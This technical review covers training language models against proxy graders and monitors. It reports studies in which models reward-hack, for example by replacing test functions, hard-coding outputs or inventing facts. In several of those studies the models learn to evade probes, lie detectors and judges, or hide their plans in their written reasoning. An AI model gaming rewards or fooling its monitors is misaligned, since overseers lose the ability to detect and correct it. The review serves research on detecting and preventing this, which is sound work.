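*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the closest published test of the whole cycle. Ye and Benton trained a policy against a proxy, collected new expert verdicts on the policy's latest outputs, refitted the proxy and continued training. A stronger language model served as the expert, so they could collect tens of thousands of verdicts and measure what training on expert scores alone would have achieved.

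In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and the expert, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, criticised each story and scored it out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both settings, the proxy started as a copy of the policy's model, so it was about as capable as the policy and much weaker than the expert.

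Training directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 verdicts, raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton define the "performance gap recovered" as the share of this improvement achieved by a method that needs fewer verdicts.

| Task | Proxy | Expert verdicts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Expert's grading prompt, never updated | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
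| Stories | Rubrics, four rounds | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Stories | Graded examples for each task, four rounds | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned on critiques, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned on critiques, middle version | 9,000, then 4,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned on critiques, largest version | 20,000, then 10,000 every 800 steps | 100% |
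| Plans | Expert's grading prompt, never updated | Only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Plans | Rubrics, three rounds | About 30 times fewer than direct training | About 35% |
| Plans | Fine-tuned on critiques, smaller version | 3,000, then 1,500 every 250 steps | 100% |
| Plans | Fine-tuned on critiques, larger version | 6,000, then 3,000 every 250 steps | 100% |

The rubric method used most of its verdicts for checking. In the story setting, the strong model wrote 20 candidate rubrics, each based on ten stories that both the expert and the proxy had graded. The researchers tested every candidate on the same 800 expert-graded stories, kept the best three and averaged their scores. They then trained the policy for 50 steps and had the expert grade 100 new stories. If the average expert score had fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, they trained for another 50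 steps. Otherwise they stopped, collected new verdicts and wrote new rubrics.

This stopping rule matters because over-optimisation set in within a few hundred steps and was hard to reverse. The rule would not work for the coding agent, because a hundred audits every 50 steps would use up all 200 audits available each day, and each verdict would arrive 500 steps after training should have stopped.

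New rubrics also helped less each round, with nearly all the improvement in both settings coming in the first. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain grading prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has optimised against a grader, changes to the grader's prompt no longer correct its judgement very well. Putting a few complete gradings into one general prompt mostly didn't help.

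Proxies fine-tuned on critiques stayed reliable for much longer, so the researchers refitted them at fixed intervals without a stopping rule. These proxies need a large first batch, because fine-tuning on a small one reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert. They also benefit from refitting. When the researchers restarted the story policy from scratch, the second-round and third-round proxies each recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not.

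The critiques appear to have made the difference. A scalar model trained with the Huber loss on as many verdicts as the largest version, but using only the scores, was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. Each refit restored its agreement with the expert, but further training quickly destroyed that agreement again. Another variant trained the proxy on gradings it had written itself after reading the expert's comments. This worked equally well whether or not the proxy also saw the expert's scores, which suggests that experts could give written feedback without scores.

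Scalar proxies may not always be more fragile than graders that write out a judgement. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, cite a comparison in which simple patterns fooled such graders in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers stayed robust. In another study they cover, Llama-3-70B approved meaningless answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, 80.6% of the time on average. Much of this evidence concerns answers that can be compared with a correct solution, which stories don't have. A scalar model of story quality may have more room to rely on superficial features, but neither study tests that explanation.

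Ye and Benton also tested whether it helps to choose which stories the expert grades. From a pool of about 100, they picked stories at random, those on which repeated proxy gradings varied most, or those on which the proxy and expert disagreed most. No method produced a proxy that agreed better with the expert than the others did. Agreement differed more between two rubrics written from the same stories than it did, on average, between selection methods. The test covered only prompts, which can take five to ten examples, and every story has some quality to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence about the coding agent, where 99 of 100 random verdicts may contain no exploit.

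In the smallest version, the expert graded one story in 21 during later rounds (the policy wrote 64 per step), while the company audits one episode in 250. The difference is smaller in absolute numbers, with the company doing 1,000 audits every 500 steps and the expert 1,500. If the company refits daily, its proxy always scores a policy 500 to 600 steps newer than the latest verdicts. The largest version worked with gaps of up to 800 steps, and the scalar model failed after 200. These delays are harder to compare because steps in different training runs aren't equivalent, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, with an expert that answered immediately.

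### Advantage correlation

Can the company tell whether a proxy will help before it spends a week of training on it? Ye and Benton derive a measure from what one training step does. On a given prompt, the policy's average expert score V is the sum of π(y) · R_exp(y) over all answers y, with π(y) again the policy's probability of producing y. A small change in the policy therefore changes V by

ΔV = sum over y of Δπ(y) · R_exp(y)

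Training against the proxy shifts each answer's probability roughly in proportion to its proxy advantage A_pr(y), the amount by which its proxy score exceeds the average for that prompt:

Δπ(y) ≈ η · π(y) · A_pr(y)

Putting the second expression into the first gives

ΔV ≈ η · E[ A_pr · R_exp ] = η · E[ A_pr · A_exp ]

where E is the average over the policy's answers. The last step replaces the expert's score with the expert's advantage, which is allowed because proxy advantages average to zero. Dividing by the two standard deviations and averaging over prompts gives the advantage correlation:

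ρ = average over prompts of E[ A_exp · A_pr ] / (σ_exp · σ_pr)

If ρ is positive, answers the proxy rates above average also tend to be rated above average by the expert, so a small step should raise the expert's score. In the experiments, this prediction often failed. Under some later rubrics, the expert's score fell even though the correlation was positive, and a related gradient-based estimate mostly predicted improvement even as the policy got worse.

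One weakness of averaging ρ over prompts is that the average ignores how much expert scores vary on each prompt. Suppose ρ is 0.8 on a prompt where expert scores vary by one point and −0.4 on another where they vary by ten, and the proxy's scores vary equally on both. The average ρ is positive, at 0.2, but ΔV depends on the products 0.8 · 1 and −0.4 · 10, which sum to −3.2.

The formula also describes only the next small step, and a rare exploit barely affects it. Suppose proxy and expert scores correlate at 0.6 on ordinary episodes. The proxy scores an exploit three standard deviations above the ordinary average, and the expert scores it three below. When 0.1% of episodes contain the exploit, the overall correlation is still 0.59, but it falls to zero when the share reaches 6.7%. If the exploit's odds grow by 1% a step, as in the invented case, the rise from 0.1% to 6.7% takes about 430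 steps, so the correlation turns negative before the verdict on the first episode comes back.

Real policies can fail even more suddenly. Ye and Benton suggest that their estimates were too optimistic because expert scores fall more abruptly than they rise, for instance when a policy starts producing incoherent or overly long answers. The derivation also assumes that each answer's probability changes independently, but changing a model's parameters affects many answers at once.

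The measure is more useful for comparison. Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to more improvement, and proxies that were easy to over-optimise lost their correlation faster. A clean measurement takes about 1,000 verdicts, or five days of audits in the invented case. The company would have to group those audits by task, because calculating an advantage requires comparing several attempts at the same prompt.

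### Predicting where the proxy overrates

The company can also train a second model to predict the proxy's worst mistakes, instead of improving the proxy. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots. A video model generated a clip of what would happen if a robot arm made a certain sequence of movements, and a reward model rated the clip between 0 and 1. Because a grasp that looks firm in the clip can slip when executed, the researchers also executed the movements, mostly in a simulator, and computed how good the result really was.

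The second model learned to flag ratings that were much too high. A case counted as positive if the predicted rating was at least 0.58, the real one at most 0.42, and the difference at least 0.20. The model's inputs were the predicted rating, the reward model's predictions and uncertainty on five aspects of quality, and simple statistics about the video. Kong and colleagues trained the second model on data separate from the reward model's training set. This matters because a model's errors are usually smaller on its own training examples than on new ones.

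They used the overrating model to help choose demonstrations for the robot policy to imitate. For each starting position, they replaced the existing demonstration with the highest-rated alternative if the alternative's predicted advantage was large enough and its predicted risk of being overrated was at most 0.5. In an offline test, the risk condition reduced the share of replacements that were worse than the originals from 65% to 53%. The robot's average success rate rose from 74.8% to 76.3%, with some gain in all three training runs. The overrating model was moderately accurate, ranking a random overrated case above a random other case 77% of the time.

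For the coding agent, a positive case would be an episode with a high proxy score and a bad verdict. To find these cases, the company could keep some verdicts out of the proxy's training data. It could also split the verdicts into fifths, train the proxy on four of them, record its errors on the remaining one, and repeat with a different fifth held out each time. It could then withhold reward from episodes with a high predicted risk of this error, or send them to the experts first.

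A second model is worthwhile only if it can predict the proxy's mistakes from information the proxy did not use well. Otherwise, refitting the proxy on the same verdicts would help as much. Kong and colleagues filtered a fixed set of recorded movements, so their policy could not adapt to the filter. In reinforcement learning, a risk score that affects the reward becomes part of the proxy, and training then rewards the policy for finding episodes that both models get wrong. A second model may also need more data than the company can easily collect. The robot study had 32,000 pairs of imagined and executed movements, and the company's experts would need more than five months to match that number.

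### The proxy as an alarm and as a reward

A monitor usually outputs a score, and the company has to choose the threshold above which it flags an episode. A common method is to fix the false positive rate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for instance, sets both its probes and its prompted judges to 5% on validation data. Suppose the company does the same, its monitor then has 80% recall, and 1% of the day's 50,000 episodes are bad. The monitor flags 400 of the 500 bad episodes and 2,475 of the 49,500 good ones, 2,875 in all. Its precision, the share of flagged episodes that are truly bad, is 400 / 2,875, or 14%. In general, with p for the share of bad episodes, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

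precision = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · f)

Stricter and looser thresholds on the same monitor might give the following invented results.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flagged per day | Truly bad | Precision | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 10,375 | 475 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 2,875 | 400 | 14% | 0.75 |
| Strict | 40% | 0.2% | 299 | 200 | 67% | 0.40 |

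When the monitor is used as an alarm, its precision determines how much expert time is wasted on false alarms. At the middle threshold, the experts would need two weeks to examine one day's flags. If they spend half of their 200 audits on flagged episodes, they find about 14 bad ones a day at the middle threshold and 67 at the strict one, whereas 100 random audits would find one. An alarm should therefore use the strict threshold. It misses most of the bad episodes, but the experts couldn't examine more flags anyway.

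The daily number of flags can also serve as an alarm. If the share of bad episodes rises from 0.1% to 1%, flags at the middle threshold go from about 2,540 to 2,875, far more than chance would explain. But a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 5.7% has the same effect, and that could happen because the agent's honest work has changed, so only audits can show which rate rose.

The same monitor looks much better as a reward. Suppose an episode earns 0 if the monitor flags it and 1 otherwise. Good episodes then earn 0.95 on average and bad ones 0.20. The difference of 0.75 is the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate, known as Youden's index. With perfect verdicts it would be 1. Gupta and Joshi explain that because the training rule compares each reward with the average, random errors shrink the learning signal by exactly this factor. The rarity of bad episodes made the monitor's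 precision low, but it doesn't affect this factor. The loose and middle thresholds are equally good by this measure, and the strict one is clearly worse.

The index can also be negative, in which case training favours the wrong episodes. The language model in *BenchShield* had a recall of 35% and a false positive rate of 62.5%, so its index was −0.275. Rewarding agents for avoiding its flags would on average have encouraged reward hacking.

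Rarity does matter in algorithms that also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the widely used GRPO does. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the gap between good and bad episodes is then the index divided by that standard deviation. For a whole day's episodes, this formula gives a gap of about 3.2 at the middle threshold and 10 with perfect verdicts. The monitor keeps only about a third of the signal because false alarms cause most of the variation in reward.

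Experiments confirm that models can learn from very noisy rewards. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy's peak score on unit tests fell from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%. It fell to 0.781 when both were 50%, where the index is zero. Most of those settings were run only once.

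These results apply to random errors. A monitor's errors usually follow a pattern, and training amplifies errors that do. If most of the 2,475 false alarms concern honest edits to test files, the agent learns to leave outdated tests alone. Missed exploits are more dangerous. Suppose the 500 bad episodes consist of 400 that delete tests, all of which the monitor flags, and 100 that hard-code the expected outputs, none of which it flags. Overall recall is 80%, but recall on hard-coding is zero. As long as hard-coding is rewarded, training suppresses the deletions and reinforces the hard-coding, until the monitor's recall on the remaining exploits is close to zero.

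In a controlled experiment in the survey, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". Training against this checker reduced the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the policy did not adopt the trick.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore only a rough guide to how well a proxy will work as a reward. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate model improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

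## Using the proxy during training, and how models learn to evade it

A monitor can score an episode within seconds, so the company can act on a flag before the next training update. How the company responds matters as well as the monitor's accuracy, because only some responses reward the policy for avoiding flags.

### Four responses to a flag

Under a proportional penalty, each episode loses reward according to its score. If R is the ordinary reward, s the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and w the weight of the penalty, the policy trains on

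R − w · s

Honest episodes that score above zero also lose a little reward, and any change that lowers the score raises the reward slightly. A fixed penalty subtracts w only if the score s exceeds a threshold. Lowering the score then raises the reward only if the score drops below the threshold, so the rewards carry less information about what the monitor reacts to.

The company can also drop flagged episodes from training, which researchers call screening or filtering. The algorithm ignores the rewards of dropped episodes and leaves them out of the average it compares the other rewards to.

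Parameter isolation leaves the rewards unchanged. The company adds a small set of removable parameters to the policy, lets flagged episodes update only those parameters, and deletes them after training.

For an exploit that earns 1 and a penalty of weight 2, the four responses work out as follows.

| Response | If the monitor flags the exploit | If the monitor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty (scores of 0.9 and 0.1) | Earns −0.8 | Earns 0.8 |
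| Fixed penalty | Earns −1 | Earns 1 |
| Dropping | No effect on the policy | Earns 1 |
| Parameter isolation | Earns 1, changes only the removable parameters | Earns 1, changes all trainable parameters |

Evasion is a change in the policy's behaviour that lowers the monitor's score while the misbehaviour continues. Evasion raises the reward for an exploit by 2 under a fixed penalty but does not raise it under parameter isolation.

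### The recall that a penalty needs

Suppose an honest attempt by the coding agent succeeds 30% of the time and then earns 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and an exploit always earns 1. The company gives every flagged episode −1 instead, and the monitor flags 5% of honest work by mistake. An honest attempt is then worth

0.95 · 0.30 + 0.05 · (−1) = 0.235

With r for the monitor's recall, the share of exploits it flags, an exploit is worth

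(1 − r) · 1 + r · (−1) = 1 − 2r

Honest work earns a higher expected reward than the exploit only if 1 − 2r is below 0.235, so recall (r) must exceed about 38%. At 80% recall, the exploit's expected reward is −0.6, and training suppresses it. If evasion cuts recall to 20%, the expected reward rises to 0.6, more than twice that of honest work, and training makes the exploit more common.

A harsher penalty lowers the recall that the company needs.

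| Reward for a flagged episode | Value of an honest attempt | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 72% |
| −1 | 0.235 | 38% |
| −3 | 0.135 | 22% |
| −10 | −0.215 | 11% |

In the last row, however, false alarms push the average reward for honest work below 0. An empty submission that the monitor never flags earns 0, so training would teach the agent to submit nothing. With these numbers, that happens once the penalty for a flag exceeds 5.7.

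Easier tasks also help. If honest attempts succeeded 60% of the time, they would be worth 0.52 under the original penalty, and 24% recall would be enough.

Dropping flagged samples has no such break-even point. A flagged exploit isn't penalized and a missed one earns its full reward, so the exploit still spreads at any recall below 100%, only more slowly. In the invented case, the exploit's odds grow by 1% a step. If the monitor misses one exploit in five at random, roughly a fifth of that growth remains, and over five days the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 instead of 145. That delay would be valuable because verdicts are arriving by then. But if the monitor always misses one form of the exploit and always catches the others, the form it misses still grows at the full 1%.

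### Recall before and after training

These thresholds refer to recall on the exploits the policy currently produces, which can fall far below the recall developers measured before training.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with a lie detector, a linear probe on a language model's activations. Each example in their dataset pairs a truthful answer with one that contradicts facts in the prompt. They simulated a cheap labeller who prefers the lie unless the detector flags it, and an expensive labeller who reviews flagged answers and prefers the truth. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They used these values to generate comparisons, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then trained a policy against the reward model. The detector did not score the policy's new answers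 during training.

The outcome depended heavily on the settings. Some policies trained with GRPO, an on-policy algorithm, lied in more than 85% of their answers and evaded the detector. Others became honest, either because the detector had high enough recall or because a strong KL penalty kept the policy's answer probabilities close to those of the model it started from. With DPO, an off-policy algorithm, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy has little opportunity to discover lies that get past the detector.

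With Cundy and Gleave's values, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3r, where r is the detector's recall, so honesty should earn more than lying whenever recall exceeds one third. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters and set the detector to catch 99% of lies, which made the average reward for a lie −0.97. Yet after training, 34% of answers from the smallest model (1 billion parameters) were undetected lies. The average no longer applied once the policy had shifted toward lies that the detector missed.

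The figure fell to 14% for the largest model. It could have risen instead, because a larger reward model also learns the labellers' preferences more precisely, including their preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried giving flagged answers a negative reward without sending them to the expensive labeller. This worked about as well when the detector's recall was high, so experts might only need to supply the detector's training examples. But detectors trained on a different kind of data raised too many false alarms on the new task to be practical.

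The method suits slow experts in one way, because they finish labelling before reinforcement learning begins, so a five-day wait delays the start of training rather than every step. Both studies used simulated labellers, though, and the assumption that a cheap labeller favours any lie that goes unnoticed is deliberately harsh.

### Probes and judges as penalties

Training puts more direct pressure on a monitor that is part of the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in three environments with a loophole. They ran each setup ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first, and nothing in its prompts or prior fine-tuning encouraged it to cheat.

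In the coding environment, the model earned 3 points for solving a programming problem, plus half a point if its code compiled. It could also get the 3 points by replacing the function that ran the tests. In the medical environment, patients ended their questions by suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient instead. In the biography environment, the model wrote a paragraph about a famous person. The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, so the model learned to invent some.

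Wong, Engels and Nanda first tried a probe and a language-model judge in the coding environment. They trained the probe on other datasets about deception and similar behaviour, and gave the judge, Qwen3 235B, a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The model lost 3 points for each flag. By the end of most runs, exploits still outnumbered correct solutions. Models trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

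Part of this failure follows from the rewards alone. When hacking began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they earned about 1.55 points on average before penalties, compared with 3.5 for an exploit. On exploits from earlier runs, the judge had 67% recall and a 3.5% false positive rate. At those rates, an exploit averages 1.48 points after penalties and an honest attempt 1.45. The probe had 51% recall and a 9.6% false positive rate, which gives 1.97 points for an exploit and 1.26 for an honest attempt. So even before the policy adapted, neither monitor made honest attempts clearly more rewarding than exploits.

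### Why random errors do less harm

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared these monitors with artificial ones, made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. They calculate that with a 90%-accurate artificial monitor, an exploit is worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, so training should favor honest attempts. The artificial monitors did suppress hacking better than the real ones.

The 70%-accurate version did at least as well as the real monitors, both at suppressing exploits and at preserving the model's coding ability. It should have done much worse than the judge, because it catches only 70% of exploits and flags 30% of honest work. By the same calculation, an exploit is then worth 1.4 points and an honest attempt only 0.65.

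The most plausible explanation is that random errors give the policy nothing to learn, because every variant of an exploit is equally likely to be flagged. The company can get a rough idea of how systematic its own monitor's errors are by checking whether the cases the monitor misses resemble one another.

Wong, Engels and Nanda found that exploits were more likely to get past the judge when they came with explanatory text or apparent testing. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs and 29% in monitored ones. However, each feature was only weakly related to the judge's errors, so together they may explain only part of the evasion.

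The researchers could separate two kinds of probe evasion by running the same answers through the original model. In semantic evasion, the policy writes answers that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, training changes the policy's activations so the probe gives the same text a lower score than before. Semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once hacking was common. By the end, the probe's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were on average 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original's. The change was concentrated at and near the layer the probe read.

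This result conflicts with an earlier study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, that study found that a strong enough KL penalty, or a heavier weight on the probe, prevents such evasion. Wong, Engels and Nanda also used a KL penalty, though a small one, and found that an ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to shift the activations. Either way, the policy needs only rewards that vary with the probe's score, not access to the probe's workings, to learn to evade the probe.

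### A second judge is not an independent check

A second monitor that never affects the reward can also lose accuracy as a model learns to evade the first, which makes it less useful for detecting evasion. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this on the first three runs with the Qwen judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other models that had played no part in the training judged the same answers, and their accuracy dropped by 30% to 34%.

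With three runs, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence interval for one of the three judges runs from 12% to 48%. The other judges also used the same prompt, so a better prompt or a much stronger model might have held up. But if language models share weaknesses, agreement among several of them is poor evidence that an episode is honest. The company still needs verdicts from experts who examine what the code does.

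More capable judges worked better when they supplied the penalty themselves. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate before training, at about 85%, but models trained against GLM later solved 19.4% of problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM less accurate by the end of training.

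### Suppression and evasion pull in opposite directions

Wong, Engels and Nanda then varied how strongly the monitor influenced the reward. They measured this over the first 20 steps, before hacking appeared, as

average of |penalty| / (reward for correct code + reward for code that compiles)

They changed this ratio by varying the type of response, the penalty weight (from half to double the reward for a correct solution), and the threshold. Setups with a higher ratio had fewer hacking runs (a correlation of −0.65). Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop hacking. In those runs, the model could keep hacking without evading the monitor, because the exploit still yielded enough reward despite occasional penalties.

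But the setups with more influence also produced more representation evasion in the probes, though this relationship was weaker. The heaviest proportional penalty caused a different failure in 40% of its runs, where the model stopped solving problems and produced trivial, empty or garbled answers that received low monitor scores. This corresponds to the last row of the penalty table above, where false alarms make honest work worth less than doing nothing. The collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs across all the experiments, including two that had nothing to do with a monitor.

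One run showed that evasion can develop without any misconduct. Its probe had a loose threshold and initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. No hacking emerged in 400 steps, but the model's activations gradually shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe's recall on a fixed set of known exploits fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the episodes would have missed this and kept relying on the weakened monitor. Re-scoring known exploits with the current policy's activations would have exposed the problem, and the company can do this every day without new audits.

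### What dropping episodes prevented

In Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiments, dropping the episodes that the probe flagged completely stopped representation evasion. Dropped episodes don't affect the policy, so training never directly penalizes what the probe detected. Hacking could still spread through exploits that the probe missed from the start. With the language-model judge, dropping episodes worked no better than penalizing them.

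Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every episode that met their definition of reward hacking, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Their definition required the model to replace the test function and also fail the real tests. Episodes that replaced the function but contained a correct solution stayed in training and earned full marks. Failed attempts at the exploit also stayed in, and still earned the half point for code that compiled. The policy therefore learned to replace the tests habitually, including in some episodes where its solution was wrong.

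A penalty avoids part of this problem because it discourages the model from replacing the tests whenever doing so leads to a successful exploit. The problem gives the company another reason to have experts record attempts separately from successes. If the company plans to drop episodes with successful exploits, it should also drop those with failed attempts.

### Re-running with a probe made for the run

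The most effective probe was trained on the model's own exploits. Wong, Engels and Nanda took answers from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned to hack, trained a probe on them, and repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty. Hacking did not become widespread in any of the repeated runs, and there was no representation evasion.

They also used the probe in seven runs with new seeds. It still suppressed hacking, but its scores on the trained model's activations fell by 0.32, about as much as the ordinary probe's. Changing the order of the training data was apparently enough to make the probe easier to evade. Three successful repeats are a small sample. The researchers also consider the method too expensive for most large training runs, because a developer has to train a model to hack before training it properly. A company that has to repeat a run anyway avoids this extra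 expense, because it has already paid for the first run.

### Improved designs and their limits

Wong, Engels and Nanda applied these lessons to the medical and biography environments. They loosened the monitors' thresholds to raise recall, replaced hard tasks with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and dropped episodes that probes flagged instead of penalising them. The evidence for using easier tasks came from the coding environment, where all unmonitored runs on hard problems led to hacking, compared with 60% on easy problems. Doubling the length of the easy-problem runs barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not just delayed the hacking.

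In the medical environment, the improved probe reduced the rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2, both to about the level of training without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. To achieve its reduction, the probe's recall had to rise from 18% to 75%, which raised its false positive rate from 10% to 48%. Using the probe as a penalty would have punished almost half of all good answers, but using it as a filter mainly reduced the amount of training data.

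In the biography task, the improved judge lowered the hallucination rate by 86.2 points, while the original judge had not lowered it at all. The biographies were still less accurate than those from training without the loophole. Wikipedia supported 32% of their claims, compared with 49% for training without the loophole. The improved probe lowered hallucination by only 9 points. It had 68% recall on its validation data but only about 30% on the hallucinations that emerged as hacking increased rapidly. Dropping episodes and using easier subjects made the probe slightly worse.

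The researchers could measure results only because these environments have known loopholes and correct labels. They also used some of the labeled data to set thresholds, which a company can't do for an exploit its experts haven't found yet.

### Penalising written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor can search this reasoning for signs of an exploit, which may include plans that would be hard to recognise in the finished code. If the monitor detects exploits well, developers may be tempted to add its score to the reward.

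*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) used a monitor during reinforcement learning. According to Cundy and Gleave, the monitor read the model's reasoning and penalised plans to hack the reward, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda warn that such a penalty may leave the hacking in place while making the reasoning less informative.

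This can happen because the reward doesn't require the reasoning to describe what the policy is about to do, and leaving the plan unstated can raise the reward more than abandoning the exploit. In the invented case, an exploit with a stated plan earns −1 if the monitor flags the plan, and the same exploit without the stated plan earns 1. Omitting the plan therefore gains the policy 2 points, while switching to honest work gains at most 1.3, since an honest attempt earns no more than 0.3 on average.

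This also makes the experts' audits harder, because written reasoning helps them work out why an agent changed a file. The company can protect the reasoning by using it only to raise alarms and choose audits, and by basing penalties on the agent's actions. That may not protect it fully, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalties based only on a model's output can also make its reasoning less revealing.

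### Confining exploits to removable parameters

In these experiments, models learn to evade the monitor because an exploit gets a higher reward when the monitor misses it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that removes this difference in reward. GRAFT uses the monitor to decide which parameters an episode changes and leaves the episode's reward alone.

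GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons to every layer. One group, the "retain" adapter, is meant to hold what the model learns about the task. The other, the "forget" adapter, is meant to hold the misbehaviour. Both are active while the model generates training episodes. An unflagged episode updates both adapters, but a flagged one updates only the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two updates are

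retain update = gradient from unflagged episodes + gradient from anchor episodes

forget update = gradient from unflagged episodes + 2 · gradient from flagged episodes

The factor of 2 makes up for the retain adapter's missing share. Without it, the model would learn flagged exploits more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a hidden penalty. The anchor episodes come from a separate environment, ideally one without exploits, where only the retain adapter is active. They keep the model working in the form the developer will deploy.

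Ward and colleagues first tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles, where the model returned both a solution and the function that tested it. The model could cheat by making the test trivial, removing one of its checks, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every trivial test and nothing else.

| Training method | Share of answers with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% |
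| Penalty on flagged answers | about 28% |
| Both adapters, without using the monitor | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the forget adapter | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated trivial tests, but the model removed a check in about 26% of its answers instead. A developer who knew only about trivial tests would have judged this model the best of the alternatives to GRAFT, because its reward was high and its visible exploit rate was zero. Under GRAFT, the model made the test trivial in up to 38% of answers during training, but this behaviour almost disappeared when the adapter was removed. When cheating was impossible, the final model's solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

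The retain adapter is trained on undetected exploits at full reward, but it did not learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that already earns full reward from a flagged exploit gets no extra reward for finding another. In the number puzzles, the undetected exploits did not become more common even during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of their smaller experiments the model used both kinds of exploit throughout and GRAFT still worked. Perhaps the forget adapter already makes undetected exploits likely, so they cause smaller updates elsewhere, or perhaps it absorbs most of each update. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for either idea.

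The smaller experiments used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. In each, the monitor caught some forms of an exploit and missed others. Penalties and dropping left models that used the missed forms almost exclusively, while GRAFT reduced both kinds. It often helped considerably even when the monitor caught only 10% of the forms it could detect. However, the resulting models often did the task less well than models trained with a penalty. (GRAFT's anchor episodes here came from the same environment and did carry a penalty for flags, so the monitor was not entirely absent from the reward.)

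GRAFT can also fail to remove an exploit if what the forget adapter learns from flagged cases doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. In one toy environment, swapping which forms of the exploit the monitor caught and which it missed left a model that cheated about 60% of the time. And since GRAFT doesn't discourage exploits during training, a model may come to produce only exploits and have no honest successes to learn from. A penalty works better in that situation.

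In a larger test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents, half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled only a fifth of the hacking cases. When a prompt explicitly told it to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most methods produced little hacking and the comparison was inconclusive. Each result comes from a single training run. The recordings were also fixed, so the model could not search for new exploits.

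The evidence for GRAFT in reinforcement learning comes from short, single-answer tasks and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would beat a penalty elsewhere. When they changed the number puzzles so that just half allowed cheating, GRAFT only matched the simpler technique of telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable and removing that instruction afterwards.

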